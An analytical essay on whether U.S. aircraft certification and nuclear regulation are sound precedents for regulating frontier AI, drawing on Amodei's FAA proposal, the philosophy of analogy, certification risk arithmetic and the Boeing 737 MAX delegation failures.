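# Aviation Regulation and Three Mile Island as Precedents for Governing AI

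## What it means to argue from aviation and nuclear power to AI

A single failure in commercial aviation or civilian nuclear power can kill many people, and in the United States a federal agency must approve an airliner or power reactor before it goes into service. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these requirements as evidence that public rules can make a dangerous technology safe. Their opponents cite two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner the regulator had approved, and the decline of American reactor building after the 1970s. A precedent case is a regime or event from which someone draws a lesson for AI. The lessons mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which laws usually identify by the amount of computing power used to train them.

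In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei called for AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and had until then asked for milder measures such as disclosure laws. He compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs because the modern economy depends on all of them and all can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He therefore argues that frontier models should undergo outside testing and that the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous one. He limits the comparison to the present because he thinks the most powerful systems may before long look more like nuclear materials that could go into a weapon, and would then need stricter treatment.

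Four months later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his complaint that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarizes his objection that under this method failures are inevitable, and the stakes of each one rise as the technology grows more capable. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and wanted AI laboratories to work as the aviation and nuclear industries do, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not end in disaster. He wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to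 do this, "but other people do".

Those remarks are about how a laboratory should run. The title of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, presents them as a call for regulation. A company could adopt a reactor operator's habits by choice, because an industry body insisted, or because it would otherwise lose its licence, and what the press reported of Robinson's essay is compatible with all three. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson described voluntary measures: the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

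### Kinds of regulation, and three agencies

Under licensing or certification, a firm needs an authority's permission before it acts. The terms overlap, but "licensing" usually applies to people, companies or plants, and "certification" to products. The FAA licenses pilots and airlines, runs air traffic control, and must approve an aircraft design, a step called type certification, before any aircraft of that design carries passengers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it has no licensing or certification powers and cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations.

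Mandatory disclosure is a lighter form of regulation. A firm must publish or report its safety procedures, test results, serious incidents and the like, but doesn't need permission to go ahead. Amodei defends it as the right policy for AI in 2023 and 2024, when nobody could say what form the dangers would take and detailed rules might have produced paperwork while missing the main risks. Anthropic accordingly backed disclosure laws in California and New York. Disclosure was meant to supply the evidence for stricter and better-targeted laws later.

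In self-regulation, the firms in an industry write and enforce their own rules. Japan Today reported that leading AI executives committed to this after a White House meeting in the autumn of 2026, promising internal controls and a role for outside analysts in place of government rules. Real regimes combine types of regulation. The FAA, for instance, lets a manufacturer's approved staff make some findings of compliance on the agency's behalf, a practice known as delegation, so its certification system includes a good deal of self-checking.

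Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it ought to restrain. This can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a company for information, or hope to work there, can come to share its view of what is safe. A large company may also welcome expensive rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Capture is a particular concern in AI because some of the calls for regulation, including Amodei's, come from the firms that would have to obey it.

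### The form of the argument

An argument from precedent has roughly this form: an industry with certain features reached some outcome, usually safety, under a particular policy; AI has the same features; so a similar policy should bring a similar outcome to AI. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new case the target. The premises of such an argument can all be true and the conclusion false, and philosophers disagree about how to tell strong arguments of this kind from weak ones.

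An argument by analogy depends on which resemblances matter to its conclusion, and counting them all can mislead. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses a run of British court cases as an example of legal reasoning, and they show the problem with counting. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able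 to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer. For liability, though, the lift belongs with the bottle, because the one resemblance that mattered was that the victim could not check for the defect.

The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, gave a way to see what is going on. She set out an analogy as a table with a column for each domain. Amodei's comparison would look something like this:

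| | Airliners (source) | Frontier models (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | The modern economy depends on them | The same |
| Known similarity | They can kill many people if badly designed or operated | The same |
| Policy | Government approval before use | Proposed |
| Outcome | Flying became very safe | Inferred |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and the relations down a column vertical. Horizontal relations are the resemblances that advocates often list. Vertical relations connect the features of an industry to what happened in it, and Hesse required them to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential feature of the source. For example, physicists worked out the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid,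 is not conserved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to both requirements. It argues that a feature is essential only relative to the conclusion someone wants to draw, which seems right, and that good analogies sometimes lack any known causal link. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that lightning would also be attracted to metal points, though he knew of no causal connection between that property and the twelve. But Franklin wanted only a reason to run an experiment. Founding a federal agency on an analogy requires much stronger support, and for that purpose Hesse's demand for causes seems about right.

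Paul Bartha later started from the vertical relations. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he argues that a good analogical argument states a clear relationship that can be generalized. First, the source must have a definite connection between the shared features and the outcome, which Bartha calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it, which he calls the potential for generalization. One therefore begins by explaining how the outcome came about in the source, then identifies the features that produced the outcome and looks for them in the target.

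The table does badly on the first check. Airliners are essential and can kill many people, which explains why a government would want to regulate them but not why regulation succeeded, if it did. It may have succeeded because engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, or because a design stays in service for decades while investigators learn from each crash. The argument for an FAA for AI depends on whether frontier models share whatever feature made regulation work, and a longer list of other resemblances would not strengthen it. Amodei makes the comparison without explaining why aviation regulation succeeded, offering only the general point that regulating products makes them less likely to cause harm. The history of certification might or might not provide the missing explanation.

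A similarity between two cases can weaken an argument from one to the other. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and some infer that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is colder than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars was less like Antarctica. Commercial pressure may play a similar part in the comparison of aviation with AI. Aircraft makers and AI developers both hurry to beat their rivals to market. If certification worked in aviation despite that pressure, the shared pressure is no reason to expect it to work for AI, and if the pressure on AI developers is greater, that is a reason to doubt it will.

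Writers cite precedents for several purposes, and copying a policy is only one of them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, most of them treating that domain broadly to include weapons, arms control and the Cold War. Domestic safety regulation was one of four areas. Hatz argues that much of this literature does not depend on close similarity between the technologies, though many critics reject such comparisons because the technologies differ so much. Nuclear history gives writers concepts for describing rivalry between states and failures to learn from, such as the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It also makes ambitious ideas respectable, since statesmen once seriously discussed that plan. It is useful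 even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This defence is fair, but it covers only the modest uses of precedent. Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly would require closer similarity, and a call for an AI version of the FAA proposes a direct transfer.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who argue from aviation and nuclear power to AI tend to move between several claims without distinguishing them. A speaker may start with the fact that new rules followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, then assume those rules made reactors safe, and conclude that Congress should create a version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Each step makes a different causal claim and needs its own evidence.

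One claim is that regulation made the industry safe. This claim is only about the past, and it corresponds to what Bartha calls the prior association. The main example is the certification of American aircraft since 1926, together with the NTSB's investigations and the confidential reports that pilots and others file about their own mistakes. The claim is hard to establish because engines, navigation and weather forecasting improved over the same decades, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. The 737 MAX is a possible counterexample, since it was certified and crashed anyway. For nuclear power, the relevant evidence is how American plants performed after the reforms of 1979, and how much of any improvement came from the NRC rather than from the industry's own efforts.

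Even if certification made flying safe, it wouldn't follow that someone can copy the institution for AI. An agency depends on things outside itself, such as a supply of engineers who understand the product, agreed methods of testing it and a record of past failures. Robinson's remark that other people know how to do this is a similar claim about know-how. The relevant cases are the FAA's certification system, the NTSB and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. The 737 MAX also matters because anyone who copies an institution may copy its weaknesses, including delegation and the risk of capture.

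The claim that an accident will bring regulation treats regulation as an effect rather than a cause. In discussions of AI, people usually express it as a hope or fear that a "warning shot" might move the public and lawmakers to act. A warning shot is a visible accident or misbehaviour by an AI system that falls short of catastrophe. The case to examine is Three Mile Island, specifically what the public and the government did after the accident. The claim is only a forecast about politics, so someone who thinks all AI regulation is useless could still accept it.

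The last claim is that regulation will stifle the industry. The main evidence is the decline of American reactor building, but its cause is again hard to establish, since a utility might cancel a reactor because of the regulator's demands or because it no longer needed the electricity. Air travel grew enormously under strict certification, so regulation doesn't always stifle an industry. Amodei accepts a weaker version of the claim, that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and adds that regulators often lack the information to weigh the trade-offs well. History also can't settle whether slowing AI companies down would be bad. Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", and someone who shares that complaint would see slower launches as a purpose of regulation.

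## Aircraft certification in the United States since 1926

### How the law developed

In the early 1920s, most American pilots had only a magnetic compass for navigation. They flew 200 to 500 feet above the ground to follow roads and railways, and landed at night by the light of bonfires. Fatal accidents were common. The federal government had no formal role in civil aircraft safety.

Leaders of the aviation industry asked for federal regulation because, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential unless Washington improved and maintained safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, writes that this was not quite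 accurate and describes an aviation lobby that often could not agree on anything. Still, airlines had reason to want help, since they faced a sceptical public and lacked liability insurance, airports and marked routes. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, and for helping the industry by building and running navigation aids.

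William MacCracken, a lawyer and former flight instructor who had helped to write the Act, ran the department's new Aeronautics Branch. His first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926, required a licence for every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, owners who applied on time could keep flying until July 1927 while they waited for an answer. The first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane.

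Flying became safe slowly. In 1929, the third year of federal regulation, the United States had 51 fatal accidents, the most of any year on record. According to Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards*, that is equivalent to 7,000 a year at today's volume of traffic.

Regulators then lost much of their credibility after two crashes, which killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. The official report on Cutting's death put most of the blame on the airline, but a congressional inquiry also found problems with the government's procedures and navigation aids. The FAA's *A Historical Perspective* describes complaints in Congress that the same bureau promoted aviation, worked closely with airlines and manufacturers, and then investigated their accidents, an early worry about regulatory capture. In the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, Congress moved the work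 to an independent authority with a separate accident board. In 1940 President Roosevelt split the work again, between an agency that certified aircraft and enforced the rules and another that wrote the rules, investigated crashes, and controlled fares and routes.

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The crews were flying under visual rules, so they were responsible for watching for other aircraft themselves. The United States had seen 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, and air traffic had more than doubled since World War II. After civil and military aircraft collided twice in the spring of 1958, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency and put it in charge of certification, safety rulemaking and control of the airspace. In 1967 the agency joined the new Department of Transportation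 and was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, and the National Transportation Safety Board took over accident investigation.

The Grand Canyon collision was a failure of traffic control. Neither aircraft had broken down, and better design certification would have done little to prevent the collision. Much of the new agency's early work therefore dealt with radar, computers for controllers, and rules for pilots.

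### From application to airworthiness directive

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate. The FAA then establishes the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must satisfy. For an airliner, these are mainly the Part 25 airworthiness standards in force on the date of application. If a design has novel features that the standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for them. It can also grant exemptions. The basis may change during certification, but it is fixed when the FAA issues the certificate.

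The next step is to choose the means of compliance, or how the manufacturer will show that it has met each rule. The regulations mostly set a level of safety and let designers choose the materials and structures, as the National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* explained in 1998. The FAA publishes methods that it will accept, but a manufacturer may propose others. Getting the agency's agreement early reduces the risk of building an aircraft around a method that the FAA later rejects.

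Most of the work is analysis and testing. Engineers list everything the aircraft must do, consider what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and grade the consequences by severity. They trace the effects of each possible fault in individual parts, and work back from each possible disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They also look for single events, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike, that could disable several systems at once. Where analysis alone is not enough, they check the predicted effects with tests on the ground, in simulators and in flight. FAA staff, or manufacturer's staff authorised by the FAA to act for it, then decide whether the design complies.

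A type certificate covers only a design. Before a factory can build copies, the FAA examines its quality control, including its control over suppliers, and issues a production certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. Nobody may fly a civil aircraft in the United States without one.

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new version of an existing model can ask the FAA to amend the original type certificate. The original certification basis then carries over, with special conditions for novel features, and the manufacturer does not have to repeat any analysis that still applies. In fiscal year 1997, the FAA issued 25 type certificates for new designs of aircraft, engines and propellers, and 110 amendments for derivative models.

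The FAA keeps supervising a design after approving it. When it finds an unsafe condition in aircraft already flying, it issues an airworthiness directive, which can require repairs, inspections or limits on operation. It issued 341 of these in 1997. If nobody knows of a remedy, the agency can ground the aircraft. It has sometimes issued directives to restore public confidence before investigators had agreed on the cause of an accident. The FAA's certification service ranks this continuing work above issuing new certificates because it has the greatest immediate effect on safety. An AI regulator that only tested models before release would be doing only the kind of work that the certification service ranks lower.

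Manufacturers and operators bear most of the legal responsibility for aircraft safety. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the FAA for negligence in certifying aircraft. The Court wrote that the FAA has a duty "to promote safety in air transportation, not to ensure it". It reasoned that manufacturers and operators must make sure their aircraft conform to the rules, while the agency polices their compliance.

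### One in a billion

The best-known number in aircraft certification comes from the guidance on section 25.1309 of the federal rules, which covers aircraft systems and equipment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out how rare a failure must be, given what it would do:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
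| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

For this purpose, two deaths count as "multiple". If all the aircraft of one type fly a combined 100 million hours before they retire, a catastrophic failure that is as likely as the limit allows would have about a one in ten chance of ever happening to any of them.

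Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, even if they can show that it almost never will. The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. For example, two hydraulic lines might count as one if they run side by side where debris from a disintegrating engine could hit them.

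British regulators derived the billion in the 1960s, when they were working out standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from failures of aircraft systems. System failures of all kinds should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total directly, by adding up every hazard on the aircraft, proved impractical. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share:

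(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The accident rate came from experience, the tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. An aircraft with a thousand such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the total risk the regulators intended. The FAA adopted the British approach in its 1982 guidance and has kept the numbers since. It warns that they are not targets for the accident rate, and that meeting them on paper is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also accepts calculated figures up to about three times the limit, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise.

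### Why nobody can test for it

A manufacturer cannot establish such a number by flying the aircraft and counting failures. If a failure happens on average *p* times per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is about *e*^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%, which happens when *pn* is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *n* is about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that many hours, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

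Engineers avoid this problem by measuring the failure rates of parts and calculating the rate for the whole system. Showing that a unit fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible when many copies are in service. If an aircraft has two such units and needs only one, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well inside the target of one in a billion. But this calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If a shared cause, such as a flaw in a common power supply, disables both units once in ten million hours, the pair fails a hundred times as often as the target allows, and 300,000 hours of testing would probably not reveal the flaw. Certification therefore includes extensive searches for shared causes of failure.

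Unnoticed failures make the calculation harder. In an example in the FAA guidance, a backup fails four times per million hours and is checked only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach four in a thousand. The main unit fails once in ten million hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of losing both is about one in a billion, which meets the overall target. The FAA would still reject the design, because a 2024 rule limits the chance of the hidden failure alone to one in a thousand. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier regulations allowed the agency to certify an aircraft whose safety depended on a part that could fail unnoticed.

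The FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to pilots' mistakes. If a warning is recognizable and responding to it does not overload the crew, the safety analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly. This assumption mattered a great deal in the case of the 737 MAX.

Software is a worse problem. It fails when it meets a situation its programmers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. Every copy in the fleet has the same fault, so a backup computer running the same program offers no protection. Using programs written by separate teams may help, but Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that this approach's key assumption is that the versions fail independently, and two teams working from the same faulty specification could easily make the same mistake. They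 conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Models that extrapolate from the bugs found so far also require impossible amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, add that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that the most critical software meets its dependability requirements, which are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

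For software, the FAA accepts evidence about how the developer worked. Under the industry standard, DO-178C, developers write down what a program must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and review and test the result. The standard is stricter for programs whose failure could cause more harm. For the most critical programs, tests must show that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome by itself. The process is expensive, and it has been hard to establish how much it improves safety. A developer who completes it has good evidence of care but no measured failure rate. The standard offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

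The one-in-a-billion target has nonetheless attracted people who work on AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites it as an example of a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. The paper recommends that AI companies define such limits too, but it cautions that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that companies should base their decisions mainly on what a model is able to do. That caution seems right. The Concorde regulators began with a known accident rate, and their engineers could count how often parts failed. If an AI company adopted the target without that kind of data, nobody could tell whether the company had met it.

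### What made flying safer

Arnold Barnett of MIT has tracked the risk to airline passengers for decades, measured as the chance of dying per boarding. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures from his latest paper, written with Jan Reig Torra:

| Period | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
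| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

By Barnett's figures, flying became about 39 times safer, and the risk roughly halved every decade. The figures end before January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. Like the Grand Canyon accident, this was a midair collision. Fortune (2025) repeated Barnett's figures after the Washington accident.

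In an earlier paper, Barnett did not explain what caused the decline and hoped others would look into it, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. More recently, he has suggested that the causes are a mixture of better technology, extensive training, and rigorous work by bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB.

The Concorde arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much certifying systems could have contributed to the improvement in safety. If the British estimate was about right, system failures caused about ten of every hundred severe accidents in the 1960s. Preventing all ten would have left ninety, but a 39-fold decline leaves fewer than three, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. System failures must also have become much rarer, or they alone would still be causing ten. These proportions are only rough, because the calculation compares accidents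 per hour with deaths per boarding and leaves out the certification of structures and engines.

In 2018–2022, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group, even though airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified Boeing and Airbus models. Some of the gap may come from older or different aircraft, but much of it presumably reflects training, maintenance, airports, air traffic control and the quality of local oversight. But the risk in the most dangerous group has also fallen, from one death per 400,000 boardings in 1998–2007 to one per 1.2 million in the following decade. Safer aircraft are a plausible reason, since every country can buy them.

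Jet engines were far more reliable than the big piston engines they replaced, and radar let controllers keep aircraft apart in cloud and darkness. Both arrived before Barnett's series begins, so they help explain why flying was safer in 1970 than in 1950, but they explain less of the later improvement. Devices that warn pilots of high ground, wind shear or other aircraft are more likely to explain the later gains. Technology and regulation are hard to separate here, because engineers invented the devices but the government made airlines install them. Congress itself required collision avoidance systems on most passenger aircraft. The power to impose such requirements on aircraft already in service is separate from type certification, and an agency could have either power without the other.

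Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers and destroy expensive aircraft. After Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, American airlines began to compete freely on price, and the risk of flying kept halving worldwide. Competition evidently did not have to make flying more dangerous, at least while the safety rules stayed in force. Nobody knows what airlines would have done without the rules, because no country has run a large modern airline industry without them.

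Learning from accidents also improved the certification standards, though slowly. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that future airliners have a reliably redundant system for moving the rudder. The FAA addressed this in its 2024 rule. The same rule standardized how manufacturers assess the safety of different systems, as an advisory group had proposed in 2010 and European regulators had done in 2020. Such delays were tolerable in aviation because aircraft designs change slowly and the FAA could address urgent dangers by directive in the meantime.

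## The Boeing 737 MAX and checks delegated to the manufacturer

Manufacturers' own employees make most of the findings in American aircraft certification. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure comes from the Department of Transportation's inspector general and is cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which recounts how the FAA came to approve an airliner that crashed twice within five months. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. On the main points, though, it agrees with the 2019 report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and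 foreign aviation authorities that the FAA commissioned.

### Why the FAA delegates, and how

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years because it has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates, and because the people designing a new aircraft know the most about it. The National Academies explained in 1998 that company representatives free the agency's engineers to work on more critical areas. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

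Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, and a contact at the agency supervised each engineer's work. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorizes a company, and the company picks the employees who represent the agency. Boeing came to appoint and manage about 1,500 of these representatives. The FAA reviews their findings before it issues a certificate. The company was supposed to handle familiar, low-risk matters, while the FAA kept anything new or critical to safety.

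The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees when the Joint Authorities panel reviewed it. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and six of the engineers were senior. The representatives also communicated with the FAA's technical staff through Boeing managers, partly to limit the number of questions the agency received. The panel concluded that this kept concerns from reaching the FAA freely.

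Boeing paid and supervised its representatives, which gave them a conflict of interest. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both arrangements told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

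### MCAS on its way through certification

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied for an amended type certificate and the review concentrated on what had changed. The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

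MCAS originally acted only at high speed, in conditions airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then allowed MCAS to act at low speed and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. The software could also activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what single or combined failures would now cause.

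The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight. These sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS with safer features on an Air Force tanker. That version read two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

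The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies only to failures that engineers have graded as catastrophic, and here the grade depended on how pilots were expected to respond. FAA guidance assumed that a crew would respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. Boeing counted on the crew to save the aircraft, so its hazard assessment did not rate the failure as severe enough to require a second sensor.

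Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". The hazard assessment depended on nearly every crew reacting quickly, so even one slow reaction mattered, although it does not show that pilots are usually slow. Boeing recorded the result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone reported it to the FAA, and no rule required anyone to do so.

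Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, sometimes describing it as new, and FAA staff saw the expanded version during flight tests. But in 2013 a group of Boeing employees had agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to "speed trim", an existing function. They noted in their minutes that emphasizing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan.

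Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 MAXs on firm order, at least $1 million off each one if that happened. On March 30, 2016, hours after two Boeing executives approved the wider version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the wider version, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

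Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It originally delegated 28 of 87 tasks, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It had reserved for itself the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the MAX on March 8.

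The Joint Authorities panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the wider role of MCAS, and that separate groups within the FAA had received information in fragments. The panel thought the agency's engineers would probably have required a special paper on MCAS if they had known all the details. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators, the surfaces pilots use to raise the nose.

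Some people inside Boeing had noticed the danger. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot, a Boeing engineer asked what would happen if it received a faulty reading. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. These concerns never reached the FAA. By August 2017 Boeing also knew that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, but that never reached the FAA either. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

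### The crashes and the months between them

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabilizer. The crew recovered, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but needed the third pilot's help to do so. That flight's captain did not mention the remedy in the maintenance log.

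In early November Boeing and the FAA sent pilots warnings that did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. At the permitted rate of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about a thousand years to have 15 catastrophes.

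The FAA nonetheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Fifteen crashes would average one every two years if spread over 30 years, so officials may have thought a delay of some months carried little risk. The agency's head of aviation safety told the committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

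Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, three months after the FAA made the estimate. Another false reading had triggered MCAS four times in six minutes. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors.

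### The reform act, the door plug and Boeing's recovered authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act also gives the agency a say over which employees a company appoints to represent the FAA, and protects those employees' right to speak to the agency directly. These provisions are sensible because they closely address particular failures in the MCAS case, but it is unclear how well they would catch a different kind of failure.

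Another provision barred the FAA from certifying, after 2022, any airliner that lacked a modern system for ranking and displaying warnings to the crew. The MAX had none, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

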